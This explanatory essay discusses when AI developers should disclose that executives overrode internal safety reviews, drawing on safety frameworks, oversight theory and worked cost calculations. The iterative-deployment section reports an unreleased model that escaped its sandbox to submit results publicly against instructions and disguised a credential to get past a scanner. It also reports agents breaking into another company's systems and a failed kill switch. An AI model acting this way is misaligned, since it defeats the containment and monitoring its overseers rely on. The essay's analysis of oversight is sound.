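# Overridden AI safety reviews: disclosure before or after launch

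## What counts as an override, a disclosure and a launch

AI companies test new models and features before release, and the larger companies have staff who judge whether these are safe enough to release. A safety review is an internal, pre-release assessment for safety or ethical problems, and it ends in a recommendation. The recommendation is seldom binding. An executive with authority over the launch can usually go ahead despite it, and a decision to do so is an override.

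A developer that overrides a safety review might have to tell someone outside the decision before the launch, while it can still be stopped, or it might be enough to tell them afterwards. Much depends on who is told, since a company's board, a regulator and the public can respond in quite different ways.

Few rules directly address when a developer must disclose that it overrode a safety review. Laws and company policies on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) mostly govern when a developer must produce its safety reports. A developer can publish a report on time and include accurate test results without mentioning that its own reviewers advised against the launch.

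### How a launch decision runs

OpenAI describes its review process in some detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, meaning a developer's public policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before a launch, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could occur, which protections guard against it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

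The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones or a narrower release. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who decides whether to launch and may accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it. The public can read test results in a system card, the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so these details may change.

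Other developers divide the work differently. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, collected the relevant passages from twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At Amazon, senior leaders read the safeguards evaluation and decide whether to deploy. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. At the Korean company Naver, a working group chooses which risks to raise and the board decides. Microsoft's executives receive a recommendation for deployment, which must make the case that safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that it can be deployed in a secure and trustworthy way. Lower-level staff who objected would presumably withhold this recommendation rather than write one against deployment.

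In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found that it was usually unclear who has the final decision or a veto. They scored written commitments, and companies may assign these roles more clearly in practice. But nobody can tell whether an override took place unless they can identify both the recommendation and who made the decision.

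### Overrides and their near relatives

An override is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead against a safety review's recommendation or without meeting its conditions. If OpenAI's advisory group finds the safeguards too weak and the chief executive launches anyway, that is an override. So is launching with only half of the extra safeguards the group required. An executive who holds back a model that the reviewers cleared also rejects their advice, but this is not an override under this definition because the launch did not go ahead.

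An override need not break any rule. OpenAI's framework expressly lets leadership reject the group's recommendations, and reviewers can be wrong. (The same document promises that no model above the threshold will launch until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. An executive who rejects a finding of insufficiency must therefore claim, in effect, to judge the matter better than the group did.)

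Disagreement among reviewers does not by itself make a launch an override. Suppose two members of a panel think a model is too risky, the panel runs another test, and the chair then recommends launch. An executive who agrees has followed the panel's advice, despite the two dissents. Nor is it an override if the reviewers withdraw an objection once engineers have fixed the fault. The distinction is less clear than it looks at OpenAI, where leadership has less need to override the reviewers because it appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who decides whatever the group cannot settle.

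A bypass is a launch without a safety review that the developer's own rules required. There is no recommendation, so any disclosure would have to say that the review did not take place. Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI's framework requires tests and a report to the advisory group before a covered launch, but it lets leadership decide without the group's participation so that the group cannot "filibuster". Skipping the tests would clearly be a bypass, but deciding before the group has finished might not be, because the clause may permit it.

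When a developer cuts a review short to meet a deadline, the reviewers still make a recommendation and the executive may follow it fully, but it rests on weaker evidence. Reviewers who get one week for three weeks' work may recommend launch because they found no problems. A duty to disclose overrides would not cover this. It becomes an override only if the reviewers make more time a condition of launch and the executive launches without granting it.

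Finally, a developer can lower the standard. If the required level of protection drops a few days before the decision, the reviewers can truthfully report that the model meets it, and there is nothing left to override. Some such changes have a public rationale. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must then judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company gave up an earlier commitment to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, because if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

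Anthropic made that argument publicly, but Stelling and colleagues point to revisions across the industry that weakened commitments without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or letting them slip. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy that OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, provides for publishing material changes within 30 days of the update. A change made one week before a launch could therefore stay unpublished until about three weeks after the launch.

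### Who hears of it, and when

Disclosing an override means telling an overseer or the public about it. An overseer is a person or body outside the chain that decided on the launch, but with some power over it. Disclosure is "advance" if it comes before the launch and "later" if it comes after, with or without a deadline.

The board is the closest body to which a company could disclose an override. At OpenAI, company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on safety evaluations for major releases, though such a briefing could leave out that somebody rejected the reviewers' advice. Informing Naver's board doesn't count as disclosure, because that board makes the final decision and informing it is part of deciding.

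Anthropic is a mixed case because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, both oversees risk reports and sometimes approves them. According to Anthropic, the Trust has since April 2026 had the power to request external review of the reports and a right to regular briefings. But when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that already posed by rivals' models, the board and the Trust must approve the report, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The Trust is then less free to object afterwards.

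Regulators' legal powers range from asking questions to blocking a release, but they may learn only what a company volunteers. Google DeepMind, for example, "aims" to share information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The public has no formal power over a launch, but it includes customers, journalists, outside researchers and voters, and public disclosure also reaches every overseer. Colleagues do not count as recipients. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation on a model's capability level, but this does not inform anyone who can act from outside the company.

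Each recipient can learn of the matter before the decision to override, between the decision and the launch, at the launch, or after it. Before the decision there is only an adverse recommendation to disclose, though an overseer may well find that more useful to know about than the override itself. Strictly speaking, advance disclosure must happen between the decision and the launch. Disclosure at the launch leaves nobody time to prevent anything, so in practice it works like later disclosure.

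The same override can be disclosed before launch to one audience and after launch to another. For example, a developer might tell its board six days before launch, send the regulator a report on launch day and leave the public to find out a month later. That developer disclosed the override before launch only to its board.

Disclosing a safety finding is different from disclosing an override. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, so a developer can inform the public before a launch and within a day of a finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* followed on September 1 with the firmer judgement that the model did meet the critical threshold. These disclosures were about what the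 model can do. An override is a decision about what to do with such a finding, and a company might publish the finding without the decision.

### A launch in stages

A launch is the moment when a model or feature becomes available to people outside the developer. Many models have several launches, and an important stage, internal use, comes before all of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes models moving from research in sealed-off environments to practical use by OpenAI's employees, and then to availability outside the company, with a safety review before each move. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment.

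Internal use is not a launch, and *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that very little is publicly known about it. It can still do harm. eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing in the summer of 2026. If an executive overrides reviewers who objected to internal use, a disclosure made "before launch" may come weeks after the risk began. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would address this by letting regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

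Outside access often starts with a limited preview for selected users, so that developers can watch how people use the model and patch problems before opening it further. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends this approach to makers of AI video generators. Reviewers can make such a preview a condition, for example by approving access for a few hundred vetted customers and advising against general availability, when anyone can sign up. If an executive opens the model to everyone the following week, the override comes after the model's first launch but before its main one.

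The most consequential form of launch is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places release options on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, and a developer can move a model toward the open end but not back. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot revoke weights once they are out, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses.

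The time between release stages varies widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the largest version of its early language model GPT-2 as downloadable weights 264 days after announcing the model, while the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 at once and published the weights eleven days later. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were announced and their weights published on the same day, which left no time for a warning from early use to change the plan. Even after the weights are published, not everyone can run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3. Statutes add their own definitions, such as California's definition of "deploy", so a claim about disclosure "before launch" is unclear unless the stage is specified.

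### An invented timeline

An invented case puts dates on all this.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| -10 | Reviewers advise against release |
| -7 | An executive rejects the advice |
| 0 | The model launches |
| +30 | The public learns of the override |

The example leaves open when the board and any regulator hear of it.

On day -10, ten days before launch, the reviewers can still press their case or propose a narrower launch, and the executive can still delay, pay for the missing safeguards or agree with the reviewers. A board that hears of the advice at this point can ask to question the reviewers before anyone has committed to a decision.

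The override can be disclosed from day -7, a week before launch. A board with powers like those of OpenAI's can demand the documents and reverse the decision. A regulator can block the launch if the law allows; otherwise it can ask questions and issue warnings. Customers who learn of the override can postpone their purchases, and journalists can ask the executive for reasons, but neither can order a halt. A week is a short time for a board to understand a technical dispute, so a rule might impose a standstill period, a fixed time between disclosure and launch in which an overseer can act. A five-day period would fit the current schedule. A 14-day period starting on day -7 would delay the launch to day +7 at the earliest.

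From day 0, disclosing an override comes too late to prevent the launch and can only help repair its effects. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a board or regulator that learns of the override on day +1 can still press for withdrawal or tighter limits, though these become more disruptive as customers come to depend on the product. If the developer released the model's weights, it can warn users and issue a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

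By day +30, people have used the model for a month without knowing that the reviewers objected. After a disclosure on that day, the public can demand an explanation, stop using the product and read the company's next system card more skeptically. A regulator that first learns of the override from the news can open an inquiry. There may also be evidence by then on whether the reviewers were right. But if day 0 opened only a limited preview and general availability is set for day +45, the public hears of the override fifteen days before most people can use the model.

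## The case for disclosure before launch

The argument for telling an overseer of an override before the launch has four steps.

1. Oversight works only if the overseer can change the outcome.
2. A launch reduces how much of the outcome anyone can still change.
3. The executive who overrode the safety review has an interest in the overseer hearing late.
4. So the developer must tell the overseer before the launch, and the executive should not choose the moment.

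Much of the theory behind disclosure before launch comes from political scientists who study how the US Congress controls federal agencies. They describe a similar problem, in which someone with delegated authority and better information makes a decision, and those who delegated the authority may learn of it too late to object. They were not writing about companies, and their theory applies only loosely in places.

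### Whether punishment is enough

An overseer can influence a launch without stopping it. A board can dismiss a chief executive months after a launch, and a regulator can fine the company. An executive who foresees this will be careful beforehand, so the timing of disclosure may hardly matter as long as it eventually happens. Experience in government somewhat supports this. Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight has a significant effect on how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

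Deterrence of this kind depends on the executive believing the threat. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) that an agency with its own preferences will hold back only if its political overseers can undo its actions or punish it. They gave reasons why agencies might not believe Congress's threats, and an AI executive could have similar doubts about a board's. If the launch makes money, the directors may not want to dismiss the person responsible. If the harm takes two years to appear, that person may have left. And no fine on a company makes up for a very large loss to other people. Fear of punishment can therefore stand in for the power to stop a launch when the harm is modest and appears quickly, but it is a poor substitute for that power when the risks are as severe as those that safety frameworks cover.

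### The accomplished fact

An article on lawmaking by McCubbins and colleagues helps explain why a launch would weaken an overseer who keeps all the same legal powers. Congress and the President agree on a law and leave an agency to fill in the details. The agency then adopts a rule that departs from what they agreed. The article shows that Congress and the President generally can't restore the bargain by passing another law, even if they notice the departure at once and nobody has changed their mind.

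Suppose the House, the Senate and the President each want a different policy on air pollution and settle on a compromise. The agency then adopts a rule somewhat closer to what the President wants. Restoring the compromise would take a new law, which all three must agree to (the model leaves out veto overrides). The President prefers the agency's rule, so he or she blocks the law. The same happens with any rule that lies between the three positions, because at least one of the three prefers it to the compromise. If the agency adopts a rule that all three dislike, they will agree to replace it, but they will be bargaining from a new starting point and are unlikely to return to the old compromise. Meanwhile, the people who benefit from the new rule will have begun to organise in its defence.

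McCubbins and colleagues see procedure as American law's remedy. Under formal rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change and invite comments. Often it must also publish a provisional rule and invite comments again. It then holds a hearing at which interested people can cross-examine witnesses, and it must set out its evidence. On their account, the slowness of this process is useful because an agency that has to move slowly and in public cannot present politicians with a change it has already made. An article the three published in 1987 had already described such procedures as a way to guide agencies without having to watch them. Early warning also makes agreement easier. While nobody knows which way the agency will stray or who would gain, all the parties can agree to forbid every departure. Once a departure has happened, those who gain from it drop out of the agreement.

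A company's board could find itself in the same position as Congress. In January the directors might all agree that no model should launch over the reviewers' objections without the board's consent. In June the chief executive launches one anyway and tells them in July. By then customers have built the model into their own products. Two directors who would have voted against the launch care as much about safety as they did in January, but they now think that withdrawing the model would do more damage than leaving it alone.

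However, a board differs from Congress in ways that weaken the analogy. McCubbins and colleagues observe that the President can respond to a disobedient agency better than Congress can, because the President can dismiss its head and issue orders without anyone else's agreement. A board that can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote looks more like the President. The model also covers only a single encounter between the agency and the politicians, and its designers accept that repeated dealings produce more complicated patterns. A developer that launches several models a year needs its board's trust for the next launch. The bargaining problem is therefore worst where several bodies must agree before any of them can act, such as when a regulator needs a minister's consent. A united board avoids most of this problem, though it still faces the cost of undoing a launch.

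Critics have also challenged the theory as an account of American administrative law. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, found no evidence of an oversight purpose in the legislative history of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs American rulemaking. The Act's procedures give opponents of a law the same chance to comment as supporters. And when somebody raises an alarm, the current majority in Congress decides whether to respond, and it may not be the majority that struck the bargain. These are good objections to the theory's account of why Congress wrote the procedures and whose bargain they protect. But the case for disclosure before launch needs only the narrower claim that early notice helps whoever holds power at the time, and the objections are weaker against that claim.

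A survey of American state administrators by Woods is harder to reconcile with the theory. Where the law required agencies to analyse a rule's costs, risks or economic effects, administrators thought elected officials had less influence over the content of rules, whereas the theory predicts more. Writing an analysis is different from notifying an overseer, so the result does not refute the case for notice. But it suggests that extra paperwork before a decision can strengthen the people who write it.

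### A worked calculation

How much power a launch takes away depends on the product. The following example is illustrative, and all its figures are invented.

In a hypothetical case, a model has a 0.2 probability of causing a loss of 100 units, so the expected harm is 20 units. If an overseer stops the launch, the developer repairs the fault and the harm does not occur, but the delay causes a loss of 5 units. Stopping the launch therefore has an expected net benefit of 15 units.

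If the same overseer learns of the override after the launch, some of the harm can no longer be prevented, and withdrawing the model would avert only 40% of the total, or 8 units. Withdrawal also costs more than delay would have, because customers now rely on the product. If it costs 10 units, withdrawing the model would mean a net loss of 2. Leaving it on the market is therefore the right choice given when the overseer found out, though an outsider might call it negligent.

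In a second version, the launch is easier to reverse. Withdrawing the model prevents 90% of the harm, or 18 units, at a loss of 6 units. The overseer withdraws it for a net gain of 12, only 3 less than if it had learned of the override before launch.

| | Notice before launch | Notice after launch, hard to reverse | Notice after launch, easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | 20 | 8 | 18 |
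| Cost of acting | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Net gain from acting | 15 | −2 | 12 |
| Overseer's best choice | Stop the launch | Leave the model out | Withdraw it |
| Loss from late notice | none | 15 | 3 |

Let H be the expected harm, D the cost of delay, s the share of the harm that withdrawal averts and W the cost of withdrawal. The overseer withdraws the model only if sH is greater than W. If stopping the launch was worthwhile, meaning H is greater than D, the loss from late notice is (H − D) minus the larger of (sH − W) and zero. If the expected harm is 20 and withdrawal costs 10, the overseer acts only if withdrawal averts more than half the harm. Raising that share from 40% to 49% is worth nothing, because the overseer still would not act.

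So the strength of the case for advance disclosure depends on reversibility, meaning both whether the developer can withdraw the product and whether withdrawing it undoes the harm. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not released weights. However, if a hosted model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, switching it off the next day does not undo the harm to the victim. A model on a company's own servers can therefore still belong in the middle column of the table, even if the company can fully withdraw it.

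The example also assumes that the reviewers were roughly right. If the true expected harm were 3 rather than 20, stopping the launch would lose 2 units. An overseer who had notice could still let the launch proceed, and giving notice would have been almost no burden. A compulsory pause, however, would delay the developer whether or not the reviewers were right.

### The value of waiting

The reasoning so far assumes fixed odds, but an overseer could often learn more by waiting. It may then be worth postponing even a launch that looks beneficial on the present evidence. This idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considered projects that permanently destroy a natural environment. Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying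 an irreversible action.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the idea in a two-period model, which can be applied to a launch using invented figures. Launching now brings 5 units in the first period, which a delay would forgo. In the second period, the AI model brings 25 units if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8. If it is unsafe, it brings the same 25 units but also causes a loss of 100, for a net of −75. The second period is therefore worth 5 on average (20 minus 15), and launching now is worth 10 in total. An overseer who looks only at averages would allow the launch.

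Suppose instead that the overseer waits one period while staff run tests that settle whether the model is safe. The overseer gives up the first 5 units but then allows the launch only if the model passes, which is worth 0.8 × 25, or 20. That is twice the value of launching at once. The quasi-option value is 15, the difference between waiting with the tests (20) and waiting without them (5). It equals the expected loss the overseer avoids by being able to refuse the launch if the model is unsafe.

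Irreversibility produces this result. If the developer could cancel the launch without cost at the end of the first period, before the large loss occurred, it could take the early 5 units, run the same tests and withdraw the model if it failed. That would be worth 25, and waiting would be a mistake. Even when a launch is irreversible, delay is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher only wanted the irreversibility counted against the benefits. In this example, launching at once would have been right if the first period had been worth 20 instead of 5.

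The most serious objection is that nobody may learn anything by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that learning about AI's harms from real-world use generally favours faster adoption, especially when regulators can reverse it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. But they ask whether development is the only source of the information, and how much development is needed to get it. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone felling the forest.

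Developers may need real users to discover what people will do with a model, but laboratory tests before launch can provide much of the evidence on whether it would help a novice make a known biological weapon. There is a further reply to Gans when a developer overrides a safety review. The reviewers have already learned some of what the overseer needs to know, and the overseer lacks that knowledge only because nobody has passed it on.

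A small launch may be enough when only use will provide the answer. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide between public release and withdrawal. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for firms adopting AI, since a pilot lets a firm learn while keeping its later choice open. It also repeats a warning from earlier work on investment that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if there is a credible right to act, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to come. A preview would fail that test if the company had already promised a date for opening it to everyone.

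*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning about a technology both by using it and by waiting. In the model, a firm can scale a technology up but never down, and it may know more about the dangers than the regulator does. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on how fast the firm may scale, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. Because scaling cannot be reversed, limiting it now preserves the option of stopping at a smaller scale later. The regulator can base the cap only on what it knows, so a notice that the firm's own reviewers objected could help it set a better one.

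### What the executive stands to gain

Executives may have a reason to prefer that the overseer hear of an override late. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly, so it will accept risks that society would refuse. An executive thinking about a bonus or a rival's release date is in much the same position.

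A rule requiring disclosure before launch is necessary because some chief executives would not otherwise tell the board in time that they had overridden a safety review. They need not be dishonest. An executive who sincerely thinks the reviewers are wrong will expect the board's questions to take a week and change nothing, which is reason enough to wait until after the launch. But this executive has already taken one side of the dispute and is badly placed to judge whether the board would want to hear the other. Some executives would surely tell the board without a rule, since sharing a risky decision also shares the blame, and an override looks worse if the directors first read about it in a newspaper. The rule adds little burden for them because it requires only what they would do anyway.

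Perhaps someone else would tell the overseer. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress can monitor agencies. In "police patrols" it looks for trouble itself. With "fire alarms" it responds to complaints from citizens and interest groups, which takes Congress little effort because other people do the watching. Their point, as Bawn (1994) explains in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, was that a Congress that seems to do little direct monitoring may still be in control.

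Before a launch, hardly anyone outside the company can warn of a problem. Customers do not know that the reviewers objected, and they notice a fault only once they have the product, so their complaints tend to come after the launch. A board could inspect a sample of launch decisions, but it would miss some. A duty of advance disclosure avoids these problems by requiring the developer to report, before launch, that it has overridden its reviewers.

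Bawn points out that the groups who raise alarms are affected by the decision, so an overseer cannot simply believe them. Their reports are more credible if the source gives something up to make them, would be penalized for lying, or is known to want what the overseer wants. An executive who admits to an override has little reason to invent it. The executive's summary of the reviewers' objections deserves less trust, so the overseer would do better to read the recommendation itself. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that taxing AI developers for the harm they may cause fails partly because regulators cannot observe what developers expect. An adverse recommendation would give regulators direct evidence of what some well-informed people inside the company expected.

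### An overseer without power or will

A developer could follow all of this and notify a body that does nothing. A regulator may have no legal authority to block a launch, and directors may owe their seats to the chief executive. Notifying such an overseer might even do harm, because the company can later claim that the overseer knew and raised no objection.

The objection about power is largely correct. Early notice is much less useful to an overseer who cannot halt a launch. Even an overseer with that authority needs time to use it, which is the reason for the proposed standstill periods. The case for disclosure before launch therefore supports telling bodies that can refuse a launch much more strongly than it supports telling everyone.

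An overseer's willingness to act is less fixed than the objection assumes. In the worked example, the same overseer, with the same aims, stops the model before launch but tolerates it afterwards. An overseer who seems timid after a launch may be responding sensibly to late notice. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Iran-Contra affair are the obvious historical tests of how much earlier notice would have changed, because senior people learned too late of a serious objection in the first case and a secret operation in the second.

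Oversight can weaken when several bodies share it, even if each is capable. Clinton et al. (2014) studied American agencies when the president and the congressional majority came from different parties. They found that Congress had less influence over an agency's policy, relative to the president, when more congressional committees monitored the agency. If companies are similar, a developer that notifies its board and three regulators could meet less resistance than one that notifies a single body with veto power.

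## The case for disclosure after launch or in confidence

Someone can agree that a developer needs overseers and still oppose requiring it to tell them about overridden safety reviews before launch. One alternative is to disclose overrides after launch, by a fixed deadline. Another view is that reviewers advise and executives decide, so a developer owes the public an accurate account of its product's risks but need not disclose who disagreed about them. The two views differ on whether the public should ever learn of an override, but both are compatible with telling a board or regulator privately.

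### A dated record

Suppose a company must write a record on the day an executive overrides the reviewers and publish it 30 days after the launch. The record contains the reviewers' recommendation, the executive's reasons and each side's estimate of the risk.

The executive then knows that readers will compare the reasons with what happened. If the model does harm, they will find that the reviewers predicted it in writing. An executive with good reasons has less to fear. Later punishment is still a weak restraint on someone who may have left before the harm appears, but a deadline for disclosure helps a little because the executive can't put off the embarrassment indefinitely. The record also needs to be made at the time of the decision. Otherwise, an executive whose launch went well may remember weighing the objections more carefully than he or she did, and a reviewer whose fears came true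 may remember having been firmer.

Outsiders also have more evidence after a launch. Beforehand, they have two opinions and little basis for choosing between them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the reviewers put the chance of serious harm in the first month at 20% and the executive puts it at 2%. One harmless launch would barely help outsiders choose, since the reviewers also thought harm unlikely. But if the two sides disagreed in the same way over ten independent launches, the chance that all ten would be harmless is about 11% on the reviewers' figure and 82% on the executive's. Ten harmless launches would therefore favour the executive's estimate by more than seven to one. If three of the ten did harm, the evidence would favour the reviewers' estimate by about 240 to one. Either record would give a board good reason to trust one side over the other about the eleventh launch.

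A record of results works badly for rare disasters. If the reviewers put the risk of disaster at 1% per launch and the executive puts it at 0.1%, the chance of ten harmless launches in a row is about 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second, so ten harmless launches give very little evidence about which estimate is right. Safety frameworks mostly cover dangers that developers hope never to see even once, so a record of results is least informative about the launches that matter most.

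Another argument for waiting is that it protects the decision from outside pressure. If the public hears of an override while the executive can still reverse it, everyone with a stake has a reason to lobby. Rivals would want the launch delayed, and customers who have planned around it would want it to go ahead. A reviewer with a weak objection could threaten to go public and gain something close to a veto. Disclosure after launch avoids some of this pressure, though the same people can then lobby over whether to withdraw the model. The argument is much weaker against telling a board, whose members can usually keep a secret for a short time. It is somewhat stronger against telling a regulator, because companies and politicians lobby regulators, and regulators' staff sometimes leak.

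Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to measure in the units of the earlier worked example, where late notice lost 3 units when the overseer could easily reverse a bad launch and 15 when it could not. Suppose executives override their reviewers ten times and the reviewers turn out to be right twice. A standstill period loses 1 unit for each of the eight launches that go ahead, or 8 units in total. (The two that the overseer stops would have faced a delay anyway.) Disclosure after launch loses 6 units if the launches are easy to reverse and 30 if they are hard to reverse, so it is slightly better than a standstill in the first case and much worse in the second.

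More generally, if late notice causes a loss of L units and a pause causes a loss of c, the pause is worthwhile when the reviewers are right in more than c/(L + c) of overrides. This threshold is one in four for the easily reversed launches and one in sixteen for the others. The calculation assumes that the overseer can identify the two bad launches in advance, and an overseer who can't will gain less from early notice. The only loss it counts against early notice is from the pause, and notice without a pause causes almost none.

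### Releasing, watching and correcting

AI developers have their own reason to prefer learning after a launch. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a model, often to a few users at first, watches what goes wrong, and fixes the problems before releasing the model more widely or building the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from iterative deployment, "rather than just theoretical principles", among the company's core principles.

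The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* reproduces OpenAI's explanation of why it held back GPT-2. The company then expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all mental work, to arrive in one jump, and it could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that society needs time to adjust to AI and that people contribute more to decisions about it once they have used it.

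The most detailed example is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave some of its employees an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. In one task, they told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results to a public code repository. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted its work. In another task, a scanner stopped it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

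OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session, whereas older controls had checked one action at a time. When staff replayed some of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

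The episode is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence for disclosure after launch, because the model had not launched. OpenAI learned what it needed from a small internal trial, when it could still have told any overseer before launch. OpenAI stopped the model and quickly closed its unauthorised submission, but other participants had already seen the submission, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from a rival's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The technique they copied was a harmless way to train a small model faster, but people could have copied a dangerous one just as easily.

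A correction can also miss the underlying fault. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that iteration works if developers use it to find that fault, but that developers who keep patching the latest symptom will face a larger failure later.

Where developers can withdraw a release, and withdrawal prevents most of the harm, iterative deployment favours later disclosure. The override is then provisional, and a month of use may settle the dispute better than another week of argument. A regulator told 30 days after launch gets data as well as the two opinions. Delaying the release can also do harm if the new model is safer than the one already in use. But these are reasons to release early, and they count against telling a board about the objections beforehand only if telling it would slow the release.

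Critics doubt that the practice suits the gravest risks. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely, because they can't learn from that mistake afterwards. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's approach favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, an executive at OpenAI would be most likely to override reviewers who have serious grounds for worry but no proof, and that proof may first come from a bad result after launch.

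### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, is a well-informed critic of iterative deployment. He spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the reports for 12 frontier model launches. On October 3, 2026, just after resigning, he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

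Robinson traces the practice to the people who run it. In passages that appear in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he writes that they have succeeded through extreme confidence and that their approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". Releasing systems and fixing them later "guarantees periodic failures", he writes in the essay, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. As models become more capable, each failure can do more damage. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

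Robinson's examples concern whether developers can undo a release. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, meaning copies of a model acting on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* recounts a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Robinson also argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. The case for later disclosure depends on somebody noticing the harm and on being able to end it by switching the model off. Both are less certain with models that can act by themselves for days.

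OpenAI could accept the phrase about periodic failures without weakening its case much. It defends iterative deployment on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it already expects some failures. The disagreement is over whether they will stay small enough to correct. The comparison with nuclear power also helps Robinson less than it first appears, because slow planning protects people best against faults that the planners can foresee. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* endorses the kind of structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, and proposes requiring safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue. But it warns that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of those industries, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

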